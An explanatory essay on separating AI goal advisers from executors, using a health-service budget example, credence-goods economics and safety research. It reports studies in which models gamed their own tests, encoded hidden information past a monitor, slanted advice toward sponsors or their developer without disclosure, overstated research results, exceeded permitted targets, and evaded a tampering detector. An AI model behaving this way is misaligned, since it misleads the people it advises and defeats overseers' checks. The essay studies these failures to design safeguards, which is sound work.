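# Should the AI that advises on goals be separate from the AI that carries them out?

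## Advising, deciding and executing

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can help people decide what to aim for, and it can act to achieve those aims. Commercial AI products now do both, often using the same underlying software. Some researchers, including Eric Drexler, would rather keep the two roles apart. Drexler's open agency model divides planning, choosing and acting among separate components.

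Somebody has to adopt a goal after it is recommended and before it is carried out, so there are three roles: adviser, decider and executor. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the AI systems work. An adviser recommends what the principal should aim for, or how to rank aims that compete for the same money or time, but does not carry out those aims. The decider has the authority to adopt a goal, and is normally a person or a human body such as a board or a cabinet. An executor acts in the world to achieve the goal that the decider has set. A single system is one AI that both advises on the goal and executes it, while people still make the decision. An AI that also adopted its own goals would fill all three roles, which is a more drastic arrangement than the one at issue here.

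### A health service with 100 million to spend

Suppose a regional health service has 100 million to spend. It could use the money to shorten the waiting lists for common operations, such as hip replacements and cataract removals, or to treat rare diseases, which affect few people and often need very expensive drugs. At invented prices of 5,000 for an average operation and 400,000 for a year of treatment for a rare disease, the money would buy 20,000 operations or a year of treatment for 250 patients.

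The board of the health service asks an AI which of the two should come first, debates the answer and votes. After the vote, an AI runs the purchasing. It invites bids, compares offers, places orders, books operating theatres and pays invoices. The health service is the principal and the board is the decider. The AI that answered the board's question is the adviser, and the AI that does the buying is the executor. So far, the adviser and the executor could be the same AI or two separate ones.

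### Advice on goals, advice on means, and prediction

The board could ask an AI several different kinds of question. It could ask for a prediction: "By how many weeks would 20,000 extra operations cut the average wait?" This has a factual answer, and if the board buys the operations, it can check the forecast against the waiting lists a year later. It could also ask for advice on means: "We want shorter waits, so should we pay private hospitals or hire more surgeons?" Here the board has already chosen the aim, and the AI ranks ways of reaching it.

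"Should shorter waits come before rare diseases?" calls for goal advice, meaning advice on which ends to pursue and how to trade them off. Forecasts help answer the question, but even a complete and accurate set would leave the board to weigh 20,000 people each getting relief some months sooner against 250 people who may otherwise get no treatment at all. Goal advice can also recommend a compromise, such as "Clear every wait of more than a year, then spend what is left on rare diseases", because that too sets how to trade one end off against the other.

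Advising, deciding and executing overlap. If the region's private hospitals are all in its cities, the choice between private hospitals and new surgeons also determines whether rural patients benefit, so advice that seems to be only about means involves a choice of ends. Similarly, an AI that forecasts the average wait but leaves out the longest one has already skewed the comparison.

People already bring questions of this kind to AI systems, at least about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, and found that in roughly 6% of them people wanted personal guidance, "not just information but perspective on what to do next". This category is wider than advice on goals. Whether to move halfway across the world is a question about ends, but how to talk to somebody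 one is in love with is mostly a question about means.

### How one model comes to do both jobs

A single AI model can both advise and act because of how current models are trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. With text, the network has to predict the next fragment. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network's "weights", the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the right continuation more likely. This produces a base model, which has broad information but little training as an assistant.

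Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, largely through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that pass a check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. When a model is executing a task, a check can often establish that a purchase order went through, but no such check exists for whether waiting lists ought to come before rare diseases, so training for advising on goals has to rely more on human approval. Both kinds of reward can adjust the weights of the same model.

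OpenAI gives a similar outline for its model GPT-5.6. The training data included public internet material and information from partner organisations, users, trainers and researchers. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to reason before it answers.

A trained model produces only text or other data. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software, known as scaffolding or a harness, that treats some of its output as commands. The model writes a command to open a web page, and the software opens the page and returns its contents as new input. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the model stops. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives an everyday example. When a clinician recommends an MRI scan, a staff member has to look up the answers to the insurer's questions in the patient's record and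 type them into a separate portal. A computer-use agent does the clicking and typing instead.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) offers a more exact definition, under which a question-answering system becomes agentic by gaining at least one of two capabilities. One is goal-directed control: the system breaks a goal into parts, poses its own intermediate questions, checks partial results, revises its plan and determines when to stop. The other is access to an environment that it can inspect or change. A formal description of such an environment needs five things, and the purchasing example supplies them all:

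- the states (current contracts, bank balance and waiting lists)
- the observations (whatever records the AI can read)
- the available actions (the orders it may place)
- a transition rule (how an order changes the balance and the lists)
- a score function (how far the waits have fallen)

By this definition, an adviser can also be agentic. An AI that spent a week planning and revising its own inquiry into rare diseases would have goal-directed control, even if it could not buy anything.

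OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety account published with the model in September, is the clearest current document of one model doing both jobs. An appendix from later that month introduces "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and the workplace chat service Slack, and often delegates to further agents. The same model also handles ordinary conversation. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered it to paying users of the chatbot ChatGPT and also promoted it for filling in forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. A manager could ask ChatGPT which of two aims deserves priority and then assign that aim to a dot, in which case the same model would produce both the recommendation and the work.

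The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, filters, web access and connections to other applications. A customer who uses two systems with different names may therefore be using the same model in both.

Other companies are doing this too. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, reports that Anthropic's new assistant, Duet, draws on the memories, skills and application connections that a user already has in Claude. It looks through connected accounts for things that need doing, such as unpaid invoices, and drafts the reminders unprompted, so that users spend less time working out what to ask for. Duet therefore advises on goals, on a very small scale, and starts to carry them out. The market is already large. Meta's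 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent with Muse, the company's rival product, in about six weeks. In health care, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, presents better clinical answers and computer-use agents as parts of one product. Its agents work on matters like referrals and discharge planning, which are much smaller than a region's spending priorities.

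These products still leave some decisions to the user. Duet messages the user when it needs a decision. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and proceeds on sensible assumptions if the user does not reply, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. During a long task, however, the model makes many of the judgments about which decisions are consequential. An AI running the health service's purchasing would have to judge whether a change of supplier is a detail or a matter for the board.

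OpenAI also uses a protocol named Auto-review, in which a separate model examines certain commands before they run and blocks those it classes as unsafe. This separates running commands from checking them, but one model still both advises on goals and carries them out.

### Oracles, tools and agents

Writers on AI safety discussed a related division well before such products existed, and their vocabulary is still in use. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted possible advanced AIs into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle within its narrow field. An oracle could be a mere instrument or a rational agent whose only permitted actions are its answers.

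The term "tool AI" goes back to a 2012 article by Holden Karnofsky. A tool computes options and displays them, as a navigation app shows three routes and lets the driver pick one, while an agent acts. Writers have often treated tools and oracles as the same thing, including Steve Byrnes in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), a post he has since marked as out of date. Byrnes contrasted the oracle with an agent that might also send emails or control machinery, and addressed the objection that economic incentives favour agents. When a reader asked about a voice assistant that could report the weather and, on request, telephone the hospital, Byrnes answered that it would definitely be an agent.

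These terms classify systems by what they can do with their output. "Adviser" and "executor" classify them by their role with respect to a particular goal, so the two sets of terms do not correspond exactly. An oracle that only forecasts waiting times gives no advice about goals. An adviser may also be an agent, free to search databases and write to specialists, provided that it takes no part in carrying out the goal it recommends.

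### Where things can go wrong

The health service can fail by pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose the adviser steers the board towards waiting lists, when the board would have put rare diseases first had it understood what was at stake. Even if every operation is then purchased on time and under budget, the money goes to the wrong purpose. An audit that measures the purchasing against the board's stated aim will not reveal the mistake. One known way for advice to fail is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give excessive validation or praise, which Anthropic examined across the subjects on which people sought guidance. If the board reveals its preference in the wording of its question, the adviser may simply repeat that preference.

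The service can also choose well but carry out its choice badly. If the aim is shorter waiting lists, an executor could meet it on paper by removing every patient who misses a telephone call, or by buying thousands of quick procedures while people who need new hips keep waiting. The executor could also exceed its authority by signing a five-year contract when the board had approved only one year.

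Developers test for overreach of this last kind. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra did less well over long stretches of varied work. In one of OpenAI's tests for dots, a condition of the task changed partway through, and the agents responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. In another, the agents worked through a chain of related tasks and had to infer from records and context what each one allowed. Some runs were flagged for moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The share of these runs rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten, though none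 led to a severe breach. A year of purchasing for a health service would involve a far longer chain of tasks and many limits that the board had not thought to write down.

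## What can be kept separate, and to what degree

Anyone who wants the advising and acting roles kept separate has to specify what should be separate, such as the supplier, the model or the training objective. A health service could buy its AI adviser from one company and its AI purchasing agent from another, and still have the same model in both. It could also run two different models that one company had trained to raise the same score.

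### The parts of an agent

An agent needs goals, an awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. People often split these components between them, though it is natural to picture an AI agent as indivisible because a human being has all four. For example, a management consultant supplies a plan and some of the awareness behind it, while the client supplies the goals and acts. A doctor treating an unconscious patient plans and acts, but takes the goals from what the patient would have wanted.

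In the health service, the goals belong to the board. The executor contributes the ability to act, and enough awareness and planning to place sensible orders. The adviser contributes planning and a wide awareness of the region's needs, as a consultant would, except that its answers change the client's goals. If the adviser has goals of its own, the board can end up adopting them. It need not have any in principle, just as people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. But training might instil goals by accident, or a developer might add them on purpose.

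The health service could separate its two systems in six ways, and could adopt any of them without the others.

| What is separate | In the health service | Part of agency it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or prompt | The adviser and executor work in different chats, under different instructions | Immediate goals, and awareness of earlier exchanges |
| Information | The adviser sees health records and forecasts; the executor sees bids and contracts | Awareness of the situation |
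| Model weights | Two different models do the two jobs | Planning capacity, and any goals that training left in it |
| Training signal | The executor's results never count towards the adviser's reward | The goals that training instils |
| Developer or owner | Different companies build or run the two systems | The goals of the people who shape each system |
| Legal authority | The adviser cannot sign or order anything; the executor can, but only for an aim the board has adopted | Ability to act |

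Most of these separations are matters of degree. The adviser and the executor may be lightly adjusted copies of one base model, or may come from different companies and share little training data beyond the public internet. The executor might receive the adviser's full reasoning, a one-page summary, or only the aim that the board adopted.

### What each kind of separation can prevent

Starting a new conversation is easy, and it removes some of a model's leniency towards its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer or more correct when they had just produced it in the same conversation than when the identical action appeared in a new one. Explicitly telling a model that it had produced the action had little effect. An adviser could therefore reassess last year's aim more fairly in a new chat. But both chats would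 use the same weights, so any leanings from training would remain.

Withholding information works well when the unwanted influence comes from one identifiable item. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade a file of texts labelled as the work of various AI models. One model had written all the texts, but every agent gave higher marks to those labelled with the name of a more capable model. Withholding the labels would have removed the basis for this bias.

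Separation works less well when one system writes the text that the other reads. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never flagged it. The model described a Welsh teacher's finances in neutral terms, but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher's thin margin "needs careful consideration".

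If the adviser and the executor have separate weights, a flaw found in only one of the models won't affect both the advice and the execution. Separate weights may do less to prevent favouritism. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked the older model GPT-4o to match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" to good and bad words. When the prompt didn't mention its identity, it had no significant preference. When the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, it favoured GPT on 94% of the items, and when the prompt identified it as Gemini, it favoured GPT on 0.2%. Two different models running under one product name might therefore both favour that product. Models with different weights can also make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from the same data.

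For the training signal there is an exact test, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The agent can have an incentive to control some variable X, as a means to its reward, only if the arrows run

decision → X → reward.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system can earn more by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. The remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still earns reward for finding posts the user would like.

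*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies a similar idea to a toy world in which a person stands on the shorter of two paths. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the shorter path. The redesigned agent calculates its reward as if the person's position were fixed, so it takes the longer one. It still responds to where the person is, but gains no reward by moving them. An adviser trained on this principle would respond to the board's priorities but gain nothing by changing them. Consequence-invariant training goes further and aims to make the reward independent of any effect of the adviser's answers.

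Separate ownership can keep a company's commercial interests out of the advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions suggested that the assistant favour those airlines. Given a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for particular airlines in the models' weights cannot explain the result.

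A model can also favour the company that built it. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the investment was in OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this influence. The GPT models in the same test showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Switching to another developer's model would not remove the influence of values unrelated to ownership. In another test, the user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned that an estimate below 40 million would send a donation to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

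Separate legal authority limits what a bad recommendation can do by itself, because an adviser with no power to sign cannot commit the budget. The limit has to cover promises as well as payments. Wu and colleagues mention Air Canada's customer chatbot, which promised a nonexistent refund policy that the airline eventually had to honour. But the board can still use its full authority to approve an aim that it is considering because of slanted advice.

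### Arrangements that look like separation

Many AI products already contain a planner and a worker. In one example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an orchestrator plans while a subagent does research, each in its own conversation. If the health service's purchasing worked this way, the planner would decide which contracts to put out to tender first and the worker would send the invitations, both serving an aim the board had already set. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes accepting a goal in order to optimise within it from asking whether the goal is worth pursuing at all. This kind of planner only has to accept the goal, but a goal adviser must be able to recommend a different one.

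A checker that can only block actions, such as OpenAI's Auto-review, does not give goal advice either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, describes a similar classifier for the company's coding agent, meant to catch steps that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* explains that the classifier is deliberately not given the results of the agent's tool use, so that malicious text in a file or web page cannot influence it. This separates the classifier's information from the agent's, but if the board has chosen the wrong aim, every order placed in pursuit of it may still look harmless.

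Having a person approve every step does not separate the roles either, because the AI that proposes the steps may also have proposed the aim. This protection also weakens as people approve more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The website Hyrax reports company figures in which users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. It also describes a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. People evidently examine plans more closely than individual steps, which is a reason to have them decide on plans and aims.

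### Four hard cases

One model can do both jobs under two prompts. In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler accepts this arrangement, saying that one model can fill every role and that similar roles may need only different prompts. He relies on other safeguards, chiefly that people make the choices and that no single proposal or action carries large stakes. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* also proposes separate instances of a language model in different roles. The advising and executing instances have separate conversations, but the adviser may still have a stake in the execution, depending on how the developer distributed the reward.

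Farquhar and colleagues built a small version of this problem. A model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to be graded by those tests, so in effect it set a goal and then carried it out. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the test-writing step to maximise the reward for the tests plus the expected reward for the code. The model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, and its code passed them while doing badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Their alternative method trained the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests. The same weights still did both jobs, but the model no longer set itself easy tests, and its code did better on the held-back ones. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. The experiment therefore shows that separating the rewards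 in this way can work, but not how often the problem arises in commercial training.

In the opposite case, two models have separate weights but share an interest because they are trained on the same reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes search systems whose modules learn as separate agents but share one global reward, which aligns their behaviour towards better overall performance. If an adviser and an executor shared such a reward, the adviser's recommendation would affect how well the execution went, and the execution would determine the adviser's reward. The test by Everitt and colleagues detects this path. If the developer instead used one scoring method for both models but scored each on its own work, the adviser's reward would not depend on the execution. A fault in the scoring method, such as a tendency to reward flattery,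 could still affect both models.

An adviser can also start out separate and become joined to the executor later, if its developer retrains it on how the executor performs. Developers already train planners like this. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, kept an executor's weights fixed and trained a separate planner with the formula

reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

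Success is 1 if the executor's final answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. Quality scores the planner's reasoning from 0 to 1. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the planner's help minus its success rate without it. If the planner's help raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the uplift is 0.3. On coding problems, this beat training on success alone by about 2 to 2.6 percentage points. For similar reasons, *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) rewards its planner for "executor capability gain."

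Training a planner on the results of carrying out its plans is sensible in mathematics and coding, where the problem is fixed, but an adviser on goals can swap a hard goal for an easier one. If the health service's supplier retrained the adviser every year on how smoothly the purchasing had gone, the adviser would learn to favour aims that are easy to carry out, and 20,000 routine operations are probably easier to buy than drugs for rare diseases. Separate weights would not prevent this. When Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the loan summariser according to the decisions of a separate model with fixed weights, nationality reappeared in the tone of the summaries. They recommend rewarding a step for how good it looks to an overseer beforehand and never for how it turned out, although this loses strategies that work for reasons no overseer foresaw.

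The two roles are hardest to separate when the executor has a vague goal. "Shorten the waiting lists" does not specify whether the average wait matters more than the longest one, or what to do if rural patients cost more to treat. An executor that settles these questions is giving itself goal advice, and if its reward depends on finishing the job, it gains from choosing the easiest reading, just as the programming model gained from easy tests. A separate adviser does not help, because the choice arises while the executor is working. The board can state its aim more precisely and require the executor to consult it whenever two reasonable readings would favour different patients, but the executor still has to notice that there are two readings. *Architectural Wisdom* concedes that the boundary between pursuing a goal and questioning it is not sharp, so some goal advice will always remain with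 the executor.

### What the conflict-of-interest argument needs

An adviser has a conflict of interest if it gains from a particular answer whether or not that answer is good for the principal, or if its training rewarded it as though it did. This matters particularly for advice on goals because such advice is a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed. The argument for separation therefore depends most on giving the adviser a separate training signal, so that its recommendations cannot affect its reward through the executor's results.

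Ownership should also be separate, in the sense that whoever profits from the execution should not control the adviser's training or instructions. A suggestion in the prompt was enough to make the booking assistants favour their operator's sponsors, without any retraining.

Separate weights are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent these problems. The programming model stopped setting itself easy tests while still doing both jobs, and the loan summariser conveyed nationality to a different model. Separate weights may still be useful as a precaution, because training a model to execute can also change how it advises. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. Separate conversations and information can weaken a bias, and separate legal authority can limit the damage, but none of these removes an adviser's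 stake in the answer.

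## The conflict-of-interest argument for separation

Suppose the health service has one AI advise the board on its aims and then run the purchasing. Such an AI may recommend whichever aim it can most easily succeed at, whether or not that aim is best for patients. The argument for splitting the two roles has five premises:

1. Training rewards an executor for succeeding at what it undertakes, or buyers select it for doing so.
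2. The executor therefore does better under some goals than under others.
3. Its advice on goals will lean towards the goals under which it does better.
4. The principal cannot detect the lean.
5. Giving the advice to a separate system removes the lean at an acceptable cost.

Somebody could accept the first four and still reject separation, because there may be cheaper ways to cure a biased adviser.

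### Why an executor would favour some goals

Developers reward models for finishing tasks, but somebody else has usually chosen the task. A model might earn one reward for completing purchase orders and another for giving advice that people approve of. If its advice never changed the orders it then had to complete in training, it has had no chance to learn that recommending easier goals earns more reward.

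This defence weakens as training episodes get longer. An agent that works for days has to set many of its own intermediate goals, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits each early step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward. An incentive of this kind led their programming model to write itself easy tests. Selection can have the same effect without any such training. If health services renew contracts with suppliers whose projects finish on time, suppliers whose AI recommends easy projects will win more business, even if nobody designed the AI to do that.

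The second premise requires only that some goals are easier than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the purchasing AI has a 95% chance of meeting a target for routine operations and a 60% chance of meeting one for rare diseases, and receives a reward of 1 for meeting either. Its expected reward is 0.95 for the first target and 0.60 for the second. Favouring easier goals is partly good advice, since the board also prefers aims it can achieve, but the board also cares how much each success is worth. If it values success with rare diseases twice as highly, its expected value is 1.2 for rare diseases and 0.95 for operations, while the AI still expects a higher reward from operations.

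An obvious response is to change the rewards. Economists have worked out when that is enough.

### A garage that both diagnoses and repairs

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models the market for credence goods. A customer brings in a car that will not start. The fault is minor or major, and only the garage can tell which. A major repair fixes either fault, while a minor repair fixes only a minor one. Afterwards the customer can see whether the car runs, so they discover a repair that was too small but never one that was bigger than necessary.

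Suppose a minor repair costs the garage 2 and sells for 5, while a major one costs 6 and sells for 12. The garage makes 3 on the minor repair and 6 on the major one, so it gains 3 by selling a major repair to somebody who needs a minor one. If the price of the major repair falls to 9, the garage makes 3 on either and has no reason to oversell. At 8, it makes only 2 on the major repair and gains by selling everybody the minor one. With the minor repair at 5, the garage gives honest advice only if the major one sells for 9. That result also depends on Dulleck and Kerschbamer's assumption that an expert with nothing to gain from the wrong treatment provides the right one.

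Garages may choose equal profit margins on both repairs without a regulator. Customers who see the price list, and know what repairs cost the garage, can work out which repair it will push, and they will pay less if it pushes one. Suppose one car in four needs the major repair, a working car is worth 20 to its owner, and a diagnosis costs the owner 1. By Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formulas, a garage without competitors can then earn an average of 16 per customer by setting equal margins and recommending repairs honestly, 13 by always selling the major repair, and 12 by always selling the minor one.

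This result requires customers to be alike, to stay with the garage that made the diagnosis, and to have at least one of two protections, verification or liability. Verification means that the customer can check which repair the garage did, perhaps by asking for the old part. Without it, the garage could do the minor repair for 2 and charge 12 for a major one. Liability means that the garage cannot get away with a repair that is too small. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains that under liability alone, a single price for every repair works. A garage that charged 6 for any repair would gain nothing by doing more than the car needed, or by claiming to have done more. Real garages often fall short of this. In a field experiment the paper cites, more than half of the repairs that mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary.

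Separating diagnosis from treatment is another remedy for the same problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of doctors and pharmacies, and field studies have examined how doctors and financial advisers respond to such incentives. Equal rewards, verification and liability are therefore alternatives to separation. Each lets one expert do both jobs, so the customer doesn't need a second diagnosis.

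These remedies work less well for an AI that advises on goals. To equalise the rewards, the developer would have to set the reward for success with rare diseases at about 1.58, since 60% of 1.58 is 0.95. If the true chance of success were 70%, the AI's expected reward from rare diseases would be 1.11, and it would lean towards them instead. The board would probably have to get its estimate of that chance from the AI, and the board does not control the reward in any case.

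Verification cannot establish that operations were the right thing to buy. Liability requires a visible failure, such as a car that still won't start, and a wrong goal that is carried out well produces no such failure. These alternatives to separation therefore suit advice on means, and the case for separation is strongest for advice on goals.

### Whether AI advice bends towards a stake

An AI with an incentive to give bad advice may still give good advice, because developers also train models to be honest and that training may outweigh the incentive. Several experiments from 2026 test this, although in most of them the stake belongs to someone other than the AI.

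In *Loyalty Capture*, the study closest to goal advice, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should fund or cut an investment, such as a research programme costing $75,000 a quarter. Cutting it would raise this year's operating income but reduce later revenue. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the forecast was just above that target, and in others it was $30,000 short, so that a cut could secure the bonus. They also varied whether the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In every version, they told the AI to be objective and to consider long-term value.

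When the bonus was at stake, models recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget on average if they reported to the chief executive, 4.3% if they reported to the auditor, and 3.5% if they reported to the board. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but the gap between the chief executive and the other two combined was. When the investment had no effect on operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference. In a follow-up, the shift was 12.2 percentage points if the bonus went to the AI's own supervisor and 4.2 if it went to another executive.

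The finding does bear on goals, because how much to sacrifice later for the sake of this year's figures is a question about ends. But the effect was modest and varied across models. Five of the eight showed a significant shift, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. Most of the eight were small or older, so current models may behave differently.

The experiments on sponsored flights concern means rather than goals, because the traveller had already decided where to go. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight at rates ranging from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, and found an average rate of 46.9% for the open-weight group. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, raising the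 booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently followed a hint in its instructions, largely regardless of how much money was involved. None of the assistants in either set of experiments stood to gain from its advice or had to carry it out. These studies therefore support the claim that an AI's advice can favour an interest, but they don't show that carrying out a goal gives an AI an interest of its own. The programming model is better evidence that it does.

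### Whether the board would notice

Some slanted advice is easy to prevent. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero among the OpenAI models. A careful buyer may therefore not need a second AI.

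The request made the comparison visible, but it also told the assistant to aim for the lowest acceptable price. A board asking whether waiting lists or rare diseases should come first can't supply such a criterion, because the criterion is what it wants advice about. It can still ask for a table of costs, patients and expected benefits, which would expose a false figure or a missing option, but the table would not settle how many shorter waits are worth treating one patient with a rare disease.

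An adviser can also bias a recommendation before any options are compared, through its choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant can ask about a feature on which the sponsored product excels and never ask about one that the customer cares about more. The customer answers truthfully, and a second system that has no information about the sponsorship recommends the wrong product. An adviser could do the same to the board by asking at length about complaints over waiting times and never about patients who get no treatment. Separating the system that asks the questions from the one that makes the recommendation would not help, because the second system would still rely on answers to biased questions.

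So and Imas give an example in which the stated reasons would not have revealed the problem. In its working notes, a model calculated that cutting a research programme would secure the bonus, but added that the bonus should not be the main driver. In its explanation to the chief executive, the model recommended the cut, citing the departure of a key chemist and pressure on margins, without mentioning the calculation or the caution. So and Imas do not infer that the model was hiding anything, since the explanation was much shorter than the notes. In other trials, the model openly gave the bonus as a reason for the cut in its explanation.

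They also found that telling four of the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced the shift from 9.7 percentage points to 1.9. A general request to identify conflicts reduced it much less, and a request to consider all stakeholders had almost no effect. The specific warning therefore depends on somebody knowing what the conflict is. A board can easily find out about a bonus, but it would have trouble finding out which goals a model's training had made rewarding.

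Other evidence concerns only how AI systems report their work. Wu and colleagues found that when models suggested a sponsored alternative to the flight a customer had asked for, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. In the July 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. According to R&D World, the reviewers complained of unsupported conclusions, and one thought the results came from choices made after the fact. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that agents had overstated their results when writing up their research.

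None of these research agents chose its own question, so the findings do not show that an executor would recommend an easier goal. But they matter if the board relies on the executor's own report to judge last year's goal, because an overstated report will make that goal look better than it was.

### Training an adviser on judgement instead of results

If the stake comes from training, a developer can try to remove it by changing the training. Two methods reward an action according to someone's judgement of it, and prevent the action's effects from influencing the reward.

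*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and can raise its score by making the user easier to please. Under decoupled approval, the agent independently picks two actions from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

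For example, suppose the supervisor rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but an agent that tampers adds 10 to whatever rating it receives next. If the agent learns from ratings of what it has just done, honest work scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent carries out each action half the time, and asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it carries out. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to both ratings, so honest work scores 6 and tampering scores 5. Both ratings are inflated, but honest work is still ahead by 1, as it would be without the tampering.

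Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback given to an agent, so the agent could raise its score by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
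| Approval of the action taken (policy-gradient version) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy-gradient version) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning version) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ideal case, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two versions of decoupled approval scored about 7% and 20% below the ideal. Much of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval, and decoupling added to it. Penalising tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. The approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it was far more reliable than a human supervisor's would be.

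The method also assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Persuasion is a likely exception. An adviser that persuaded the board to favour waiting lists would raise the rating of that recommendation in particular, and asking about it at a different time would not correct for this.

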